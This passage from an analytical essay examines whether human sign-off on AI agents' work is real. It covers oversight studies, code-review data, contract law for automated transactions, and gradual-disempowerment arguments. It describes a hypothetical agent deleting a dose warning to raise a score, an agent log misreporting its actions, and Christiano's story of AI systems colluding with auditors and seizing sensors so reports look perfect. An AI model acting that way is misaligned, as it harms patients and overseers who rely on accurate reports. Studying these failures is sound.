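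The court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage, the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true. He found that three of the six patients' claims had not gone through PXDX. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law and that PXDX is an "algorithm". According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, they were still questioning witnesses, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

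PXDX matched codes against a list, so the case is weak evidence of how well people review a language model's work. But it suggests that when a rule requires a person to make a decision, that person can end up signing off without making one.

### Checking an agent against its own account

Reviewers with more time can still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine tells them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it would take more effort than relying on it.

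*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent showed its plan, descriptions of each step, and screenshots, but 10 of the 12 finished answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

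The agent's record of its own actions could also be wrong. When one participant ordered food, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

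For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether the agent had met it, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and others with the original one. The counts in the table are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

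| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers and were more confident in them. The study had so few participants that the size of the change in confidence is very uncertain. One possible cause is that the display put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong.

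A similar screen for the hospital's leaflets could have accurate check marks beside every term in the contract without showing the officer that the kidney warning is missing.

Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the results, which no checklist could have done for them. Some added dishes after reading the menu. The three who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect human review to remain important even as models improve. When the agent asked for approval, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. A procurement officer would need a similar option to reopen the terms.

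### Staying good enough to check

A reviewer who stops doing the work may become worse at judging it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers with a weaker understanding of the library and made them worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills a code reviewer needs. It didn't make them significantly faster on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the experiments don't show how quickly an experienced reviewer gets worse.

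Some experienced people already report looking less closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the output.

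One proposal is for AI companies to test understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop developing it until they could.

The hospital's nurse would keep learning from her patients even if agents bought the leaflets. But the procurement officer learns about prices and unreliable suppliers mostly by negotiating and comparing bids. If agents did that work for several years, she might still approve purchases but no longer recognize a suspicious offer.

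### Freedom to refuse

There is less direct evidence on whether reviewers can realistically refuse approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that naming the person who approves can help, but the effect probably depends on what that person is accountable for.

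Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that measured how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases, not whether their denials were right. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow, though ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna penalized anyone for working slowly.

The hospital could create the same pressure without meaning to. If the officer rejects a delivery on Friday, the ward has no leaflets on Monday, and everyone knows she held them up. If she approves a bad leaflet, perhaps nobody will ever trace the harm to her. A manager who judges her by on-time deliveries gives her a reason to approve.

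### Twice as much code to review

Even good reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month by April 2026, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

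The company produced 3.1 times as many changes in total as before, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the reported review rates to that growth, starting from 100 changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |

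People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of that increase, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

One reading is that review remained effective. The revert rate (the share of changes that reversed earlier ones) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so the remaining reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human-written changes, although all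 five agents' changes were merged faster.

The other reading is that review became less thorough and the harm has not shown up yet. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so counting reverts can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. The company merged 85% of changes, down from 91%, but that is weak evidence about quality when the review itself has changed. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out hidden harm.

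Both readings may be partly right. Half of the changes had been getting a silent approval even before the target, so the company may not have lost much by dropping some of those reviews. The steady revert rate is good evidence that the code didn't start failing quickly and obviously, but much weaker evidence about slow failures, such as a missing warning in a leaflet. Software developers also have to work with their own company's bad code, which gives them a reason to fix it that an outside supplier may not have.

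### Where the checking goes

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop supervising each step, the checking moves elsewhere. Someone still has to decide beforehand what an agent may do and keep enough records to reconstruct what it did. Later, someone has to judge the result, repair any damage and handle complaints.

A review of 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, found that 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools and 37 how it recorded its actions. Only six were clear about the points at which a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only four about whether whoever checked the result was independent of the agent. Two clearly described how to recover from a mistake, and one how an affected person could challenge a decision. The systems may have controls that the documents don't describe, so these counts don't show how many systems lack them.

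The work of checking a decision can fall to the person it affects, as it did with Cigna's patients. The company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. One patient, a doctor with a vitamin D deficiency, had to appeal twice before somebody outside Cigna examined his case properly. Most patients presumably paid the bill or gave up, so nobody checked their denials.

The total amount of checking can still fall. Ford needed far fewer people after moving its check to the loading dock, but it had chosen that place and kept a clerk there. A hospital that removes its reviewer without choosing a new place for the check may be leaving patients to do the checking.

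### Fewer reviews, with more time for each

An organization can't tell from its approval rate whether sign-off is working. If 6 out of 300 leaflets are unfit, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of the batch and somebody who never looks approves 100%. The organization could tell the two apart by planting faults and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

The officer's approval would be a real check if she had time to compare the leaflet with the original, knew enough to judge it or could ask the nurse, and could reject it without being blamed for the delay. She would also have to see it before the hospital paid and before any patient received it. Few organizations could meet these conditions for everything their agents produce, which is the main argument for asking people to approve less.

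Suppose the nurse has ten hours to review 300 leaflets, 30 of which are unfit. She can read all of them for two minutes each, or 50 of them for 12 minutes each. Assume, for illustration, that she catches 10% of the unfit leaflets she reads for two minutes and 70% of those she reads for 12.

| How she spends the ten hours | Unfit leaflets she reads | Unfit leaflets she catches |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 300 | 30 | 3 |
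| Reads 50 chosen at random | 5 | 3.5 on average |
| Reads the 50 riskiest, which include half of the unfit ones | 15 | 10.5 on average |

In this example, most of the gain comes from choosing the right leaflets to read, and reading fewer hardly helps by itself. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating reviews before serious actions that are hard to undo, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the person who delegated it. They also warn that constant approval requests can lead to fatigue and habitual consent, though they don't measure this.

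The nurse could then sign for the 50 leaflets she had read. The hospital should record that no person had checked the other 250, so that her signature on a leaflet still means she read it.

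## Who is liable when two agents agree on the wrong thing?

Suppose the translation firm's agent deleted the kidney warning to raise a leaflet's score, and the hospital's agent accepted the leaflet because it scored 88. The leaflet was one of the 250 the nurse didn't read. A patient with weak kidneys then takes two tablets a day instead of one and falls ill. The hospital pays for his treatment and wants the money back from the firm.

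Its chances under contract law often depend on what somebody knew, noticed or relied on, and nobody at either organization had read the leaflet.

### What sales law expects of a buyer

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has enacted, governs sales of goods. Section 2-513 gives the buyer a right to inspect the goods before accepting or paying for them. Under the Maine Legislature's *Buyer's right to inspection of goods*, the buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost if the goods don't conform and the buyer rejects them. According to the official comment published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the parties can agree to different arrangements, so two agents could presumably agree to remove the buyer's right to inspect.

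Under section 2-606, a buyer can accept goods without inspecting them, as long as it had a reasonable opportunity to do so. It accepts them by telling the seller that they conform or that it will keep them despite a fault, or by waiting too long to reject them. It can still claim damages after that, but only if it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the fault or should have discovered it.

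The UN sales convention, which covers many sales between businesses in different countries, requires the buyer to examine the goods, or have someone else examine them, as soon as practicable. The buyer loses its claim if it doesn't report a fault within a reasonable time after it should have found it.

An agent could probably carry out these inspections. But a court would still ask what the buyer should have discovered, and it might well decide that a hospital should compare medical leaflets with the originals. In that case, the hospital could not excuse a late complaint by saying it had not read the leaflets.

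The implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, in section 2-315, comes closest to protecting a need that nobody wrote down. It applies when the seller has reason to know both what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to supply suitable goods. The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with the text, explain that most people buy shoes for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains.

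According to these comments, the buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the purpose, only that the circumstances made it apparent. But the buyer must have relied on the seller. A buyer who insists on a particular brand is relying on his own judgment, so he doesn't get this warranty. The warranty also normally prevails over a conflicting one, according to the comments, unless the buyer took responsibility for supplying the technical specifications.

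That exception could hurt the hospital's case because the hospital chose the readability score and the glossary match. The hospital could reply that it chose only those two measurements and relied on the firm for everything else a competent translator does. The firm could also have excluded the warranty with a conspicuous statement in the contract, although it is unclear what "conspicuous" means when only software reads the contract.

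Translation is also mainly a service, and Article 2 covers goods, so a court might ask whether the firm used reasonable skill and care. That standard could suit the hospital better, because a careful translator doesn't delete a dose limit to make a text easier to read.

### Contracts that nobody read

The hospital can't escape the contract just because no person approved it. Every state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to an official comment that Proskauer quotes, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine".

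Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the procurement officer orders from the firm's automated system and types 3,000 leaflets instead of 300. If the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she may be able to undo the order. To do so, she must notify the firm promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the leaflets, and not have used or benefited from them.

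This protection covers only an individual's own error in dealing with a machine. If the hospital's agent had ordered the 3,000 copies, that would be a system error under the official comments. The hospital might still have a remedy if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the firm had not followed it. Otherwise it would have to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake.

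Section 10 doesn't cover the missing warning, because the section deals with errors in messages between the parties, and the hospital received exactly the file that the firm sent.

### Whose state of mind counts?

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows that the general law of mistake is hard to apply to machines. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that supplied its market with prices. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, and the market began to run out of offers.

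Quoine's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it. To close their positions, it automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, with bitcoin at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

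Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew about the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

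The court's majority therefore examined what Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the software, was thinking when he programmed it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything he learned before the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. Quoine lost on this point and had breached its contract by canceling the trades.

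The majority also reasoned that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he thought B2C2 should not keep such a windfall just because nobody had been awake to see the error.

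The two approaches could lead to different results for the hospital if a court extended them to faulty work. Under the majority's approach, the hospital would have to show that someone at the firm knew, or should have known, that its agent might delete warnings to raise the score. Under Mance's approach, the hospital would only have to show that any reasonable translator who saw the leaflet would have known the hospital didn't want it.

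But this would extend the ruling in Quoine's case considerably. That case was about mistakes in forming a contract, and the firm's agent deleted the warning after the contract was formed. The hospital mistakenly assumed that a score of 60 would get it a safe leaflet, much as the customers assumed that the exchange would work. Canceling the contract would also return the price of the leaflets but might not cover the patient's treatment.

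The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, and the company using it often didn't build it. A court would have to decide whether to examine the state of mind of the developer, the employee who wrote the agent's instructions, or the manager who set its limits. The agent's log might contain a line such as "removing this sentence raises the score". If a human employee had written that, the firm would generally count as knowing it. It is less clear whether the firm counts as knowing what an AI agent wrote in a log that nobody has read.

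### Actions that nobody expected

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide the following year. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. So the firm would be responsible for its agent's deletion and the hospital for its agent's acceptance.

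The Model Law leaves liability to other laws, but it doesn't allow a party to excuse a breach merely by pointing out that it used an automated system.

Under an optional article, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. The drafters also considered a general rule for determining what a party knew or intended when a system acted for it, but they left that to judges.

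Two law professors, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), are turning the Model Law into terms that companies could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft from May 2026, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The European Law Institute had not yet approved the draft. The table applies the optional article and these definitions to two mistakes by the hospital's agent.

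| What counts as unexpected | The agent orders 3,000 copies instead of 300 | The agent accepts the leaflet without its warning |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL: the user could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party should have known that | Probably unexpected, but the firm must have had reason to see the error | Probably expected, because the agent was following its instructions |
| Draft option A: it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected if the contract limits the quantity | Expected, unless the contract states a purpose such as patient safety |
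| Draft option B: the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the system and its purpose | Probably unexpected | Arguable |
| Draft option C: it departs from the user's own settings | Unexpected if the settings limit the quantity | Expected |

These rules work best when an agent does something its user didn't ask for. But the hospital's agent followed its settings when it compared the scores and released the money, and the problem was in those settings.

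Under some versions of the draft terms, a party that doesn't want to be bound by an unexpected outcome must also give prompt notice. The hospital could do that only after somebody noticed the missing warning.

### Who could recover from whom

The patient would probably start with the hospital, which gave him the leaflet. The hospital's best claim would then be against the translation firm, but each party would have other options.

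| Claim | What the claimant would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against hospital | The hospital was careless and the leaflet caused the overdose | Proving that he read and followed the leaflet |
| Hospital against firm, under the contract's express terms | An order for a "translation" means the whole text | The leaflet passed the contract's only tests of accuracy |
| Hospital against firm, for unfit or careless work | The firm had reason to know the purpose and the hospital relied on it, or the firm fell below a translator's normal standard | The hospital chose the measurements and accepted the leaflet |
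| Either organization against its agent's developer | The developer broke a promise or a legal duty | The terms of service |

The last claim looks weak. According to Proskauer, the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required the user to cover certain claims against the developer. A court could refuse to enforce unfair terms, but a hospital would do better to negotiate them before using the agent.

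The hospital already has the most important evidence against the firm, the English original and the leaflet. When goods are in dispute, Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-515* also allows either party to inspect and test those the other holds. It allows the parties to agree to a third-party inspection with binding findings. An independent translator could confirm within minutes that the warning is missing.

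Reliance would be harder to prove. When the procurement officer dealt with an account manager, she might have mentioned that many of the patients were elderly and asked whether the firm had medical translators. An email about that conversation would help show that the firm knew the purpose and that she was relying on its skill. If two agents exchanged only a price, a deadline and two scores, there may be no similar evidence. But agents can keep complete records, so if the hospital's agent had described the purpose in its first message, the log would be excellent evidence.

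The hospital would also want the firm's drafts and its agent's instructions to find out whether the deletion was an accident or a routine way of raising scores. The Model Law doesn't require the firm to hand these over. It leaves disclosure to other laws, and UNCITRAL acknowledges that information about how a system works may be unavailable if it belongs to an outside provider.

Even if the hospital proves a breach, it may not recover everything. It could claim the cost of correcting the leaflets, but the cost of the patient's treatment is a larger and less certain claim. Under the Code's comments on damages, it matters whether it was reasonable for the buyer to use the goods without an inspection that would have revealed the fault. The firm would argue that a hospital should not give patients medical instructions that nobody on its staff has read. So the hospital could lose part of its claim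 because it stopped having someone read the leaflets, even though the firm's agent deleted the warning.

Contract law doesn't usually divide a loss according to each party's share of the blame. If the patient sued both organizations for negligence, a jury in many states could divide it that way. The jury might blame the firm for the deletion and the hospital for the bad specification and the missing review, but it would have no formula for setting the percentages.

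### Is existing law enough?

The case for leaving the law alone is that it already identifies who is responsible. An AI agent is legally a tool, so a company that uses one is responsible for what the agent does. That company also decides how much the agent may spend, what it may sign and whether anyone checks its work. UNCITRAL assumes that existing law can handle unexpected results, and it made its article on them optional out of concern that a special rule might interfere with established national principles. The majority in Quoine's case likewise emphasized that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a chance to review the trades.

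Mance replied that courts developed the law of mistake for situations that the parties had failed to provide for. A better contract could have prevented many of those disputes too. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted, worried that if a company automates its contracts and never knows about a particular deal, it can never know that the other side has made a mistake. It could then keep gains that a company with a human trader would have to give back. The majority tried to prevent this by looking at what the programmer knew, but that may not help much when an agent's behavior surprises the people who set it up.

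Proskauer argues that treating the agent as the user's tool assumes that the developer and the user want roughly the same thing, but a developer could program a shopping agent to favor the developer's commercial partners. UNCITRAL expects existing law to be adequate, but concedes that courts may find it harder to apply when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did.

Existing law seems adequate for deciding whether the contract binds the hospital, and the contract does bind it. Whether the law protects the hospital's unwritten need is less certain. A court could protect that need through the fitness warranty or the duty of care, without a new statute. But to apply the fitness warranty, it would have to accept that the hospital "actually" relied on the firm's skill, even if nobody at the hospital had thought about the firm at all.

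## Could missing checks add up to a loss of human control?

A court can award the hospital damages for a bad leaflet only after somebody notices that the warning is missing. Some AI researchers worry about thousands of organizations removing the people who notice such things. They argue that companies could gradually hand their trade to AI systems that judge each other's work by measured results, until the economy stopped serving people and they could no longer change it.

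Some argue that missing checks could add up to a loss of human control even if no company intends it and no single AI system seizes power. This argument has developed mainly through stories and thought experiments.

### From a battery company to a whole economy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an early version of this concern in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he labeled as speculation. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It exists to make a profit, but the people in it have other aims too, and the inventor may believe in the technology. Then the company replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software. Each change is good for profits, but by the end nobody in the company cares what the batteries are for. In an "ascended economy", automated companies like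 this one form a self-contained network, and humans no longer have any control over economic activity.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch, who credits Alexander with the term, describes step by step how competition could produce such a network. In his story, software that recommends business decisions becomes good enough to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction and utilities eventually form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside.

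The companies stop using banks run by people because waiting for people wastes time, so regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm to consumers in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

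Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way. Both versions end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, stopping one company might change very little.

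Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, published another story in April 2021. In his version, society keeps adding checks. People no longer understand how factories work, so they judge them by results. One factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. People respond by penalizing fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors. Meanwhile, automated procurement systems buy weapons from automated contractors, and the people in charge of the army no longer understand it.

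In Christiano's story, which applies Goodhart's law to an entire society, each repair makes the measurements harder to fool, but the AI systems' goal is still to make the measurements look good. Eventually the systems take over the sensors, and the reports remain perfect while people are dead or powerless. Christiano deliberately assumed a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, so the story is not his forecast.

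*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but also because companies and states have always needed human labor. Workers have received about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and they spend it on things they want. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, while a state funded by oil revenue can give its citizens less attention. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and states would have less reason to look after people.

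On this view, the ward nurse protects patients partly as a side effect of her job. The hospital employs her because it needs someone to care for them, and this also gives it someone who understands the purpose of a leaflet.

### What the argument assumes

Applied to handoffs, the argument needs four assumptions, and any of them could fail.

For missing checks to add up to a loss of human control, competition has to remove slow checks. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to put them out of business. The size of the disadvantage depends on what the oversight costs. Checking all 300 leaflets at $40 each would add $12,000 to a purchase worth about $10,000, and few businesses could afford that for long if their rivals skipped the checks. Businesses could probably keep a check that added 1% to the price for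 much longer.

For humans to lose control this way, the companies' agents would also have to satisfy proxies instead of their principals' needs. The software studies give this some support, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests. Better models with more background information might narrow the gap between proxies and needs. If an agent reliably understood what its principal needed, a missing human check would matter much less.

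For missing checks to add up to a loss of control, most trade has to take place between companies, out of consumers' sight. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, but that figure doesn't show how many handoffs a consumer would see, because GDP counts final products and leaves out most of the materials and services that businesses sell to each other. Critch's story needs the stronger assumption that companies can eventually do without consumers' money altogether.

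Finally, outside correction has to weaken. Customers, courts, regulators and voters can all force a company to change even if it has lost its own checks. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these outside checks will make up for one another's failures. For example, if a government taxed automated companies and distributed the money to citizens, the citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on taxing their work.

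### Ten handoffs in a row

A simple calculation shows how faults could build up if companies removed their checks. Suppose a product passes through ten organizations. At each stage, a sound item has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden fault. The handoff that follows catches and repairs an existing fault with probability d. If x is the share of items that are faulty before a stage, the share after the next handoff is:

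x(next) = (1 − d)(x + 0.05(1 − x))

The first stage makes 5% of the items faulty, and with d at 0.6, the first handoff cuts that to 2%. The second stage raises the faulty share to 6.9%, and the second handoff cuts it to about 2.8%.

| Chance that a handoff repairs a fault (d) | Faulty after 1 handoff | After 5 | After 10 | If the chain never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
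| 0.3 | 3.5% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 100% |

The *BMJ* reviewers noticed about three in ten of the planted errors, so the second row is a rough guide to what mediocre human checking might achieve. The other values of d are only for illustration. Any regular check limits the share of faulty items, because more faults lead to more repairs. Without repairs, that share keeps rising.

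Critch made a similar point to Christiano about AI systems that do almost exactly what people want. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas 1 would stay at 1. Judging by the table, this comparison seems fair only if nothing repairs the small errors along the way.

The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions may make the problem look worse than it is. AI agents might introduce fewer faults than people do. At a rate of 1% per stage, ten stages with no checks would leave 9.6% of items faulty, slightly less than the human chain in the second row. Faults in physical goods also tend to get noticed, since a part of the wrong size stops the production line. One good inspection at the end can make up for many missing ones. If it caught 90% of faults, it would cut the unchecked chain's 40% to 4%, although somebody would have to replace or repair many items.

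Other omissions make the model's estimate of the problem too low. The model gives every fault the same chance of being caught at each handoff. But a fault that three checkers have missed is probably hard to detect, and a fourth checker running a similar AI model may well miss it too. The model also leaves out the new faults that can arise when a check is removed. Doctors seem to have made fewer prescribing errors once pharmacists started correcting their mistakes, and a seller who knows that nobody will check may take less care.

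The model also treats all faults equally, whether a missing comma or a missing dose limit, and it doesn't include power. Even in the bottom row, where the figure is 100%, the owners of a chain that makes useless products could still shut it down.

### Would a loyal AI stop serving its owners?

Christiano's main objection was that Critch never explained why the companies stop serving their shareholders. An aligned AI, meaning one that does what the people it works for want, would still automate everything and trade as fast as its rivals. But that only determines how much the company earns. The shareholders could still decide what to do with the money, and the AI would hand it over when they asked. If drinking water ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure water as it had to build factories. If it saw a disaster coming, it would explain the danger to the board.

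Christiano added that companies run by people face the same competition today, and most of what they make ends up as something people want.

Critch replied by describing how a board could stop overseeing its automated chief executive. At first the directors meet with it regularly and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without meeting them first. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly, Critch suggests, because of antitrust law.

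The hospital's procurement officer might likewise tell her agent to stop asking for approval if her manager cared mostly about on-time delivery.

Christiano did not accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. By that standard, the hospital's agent failed when it paid for the leaflet. A loyal agent that could read the English original and knew what discharge leaflets are for would have mentioned the missing warning, even though the contract didn't require it.

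Part of the disagreement is about how much work a proper check-in takes. If a few people can do one in a couple of days, a rule that makes every company keep its check-ins could solve much of the problem. But checking an AI's decisions may become almost as much work as making them. The rule would then take a lot of work to follow and be tempting to evade, so the AI would have to be trustworthy without the rule.

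Christiano also thought that competition would displace human priorities very slowly. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of its income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. Taxes already move more wealth than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

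Critch expected a bigger advantage for companies that ignored human priorities early on. He argued that if one country's companies pulled ahead this way, other countries would copy them. The automated parts of rival companies might then become better at making deals with each other than the countries were at agreeing on limits. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He said an American manufacturer would lose money by giving its methods to a Chinese competitor, so he saw no reason for such companies to cooperate unusually well. They did not resolve this disagreement.

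Some evidence about check-ins was available by 2026. At the software company that set out to double its code output, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, as Critch would have predicted. But nobody has shown that the software got noticeably worse, and the managers could still order more reviews if it did.

### Customers, courts and bankruptcies

Somebody usually has to use what a chain of companies produces, however long the chain is. Suppose two chains make the same medical device. One checks the work at every handoff and charges $100 per device, and 3% of its devices are faulty. The other has no checks and charges $90, and 40% are faulty. If a faulty device is worthless, each working one costs the buyer about $103 from the chain with checks and $150 from the chain without them.

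Competition preserves the checks only if buyers can tell the careful chain from the careless one. If they can, they will choose the careful chain, and the careless one will go bankrupt. Otherwise they will pay the careless chain's price of $90, and the careful chain will go bankrupt instead.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives real examples of both. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, and it lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. When a car crashes, people usually know whose car it was. Social media companies faced much less pressure to change their recommendation algorithms, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause. A faulty leaflet is more like social media, because its harm is hard to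 trace.

The essay proposes regulation for such cases. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed at the expense of safety, and these races ended when governments made the companies bear the cost. In Critch's story, countries loosen their rules to attract business. According to the essay, they have no straightforward reason to do so, since most accidents would harm the country that allowed them. It notes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, which provoked a strong public backlash in many of them.

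Governments would have an even stronger reason to act if human survival were at stake. They regulate companies over far smaller dangers, and a few large countries control enough of the world economy to make an agreement feasible. If governments' AI advisers were honest and reasonably good at forecasting, they would warn of the danger in time.

Critch answered that each step might look too small to call for an agreement. In 2021 he estimated a chance of 10% or more this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. By 2024, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. The two estimates aren't for exactly the same event, and neither is based on measurement.

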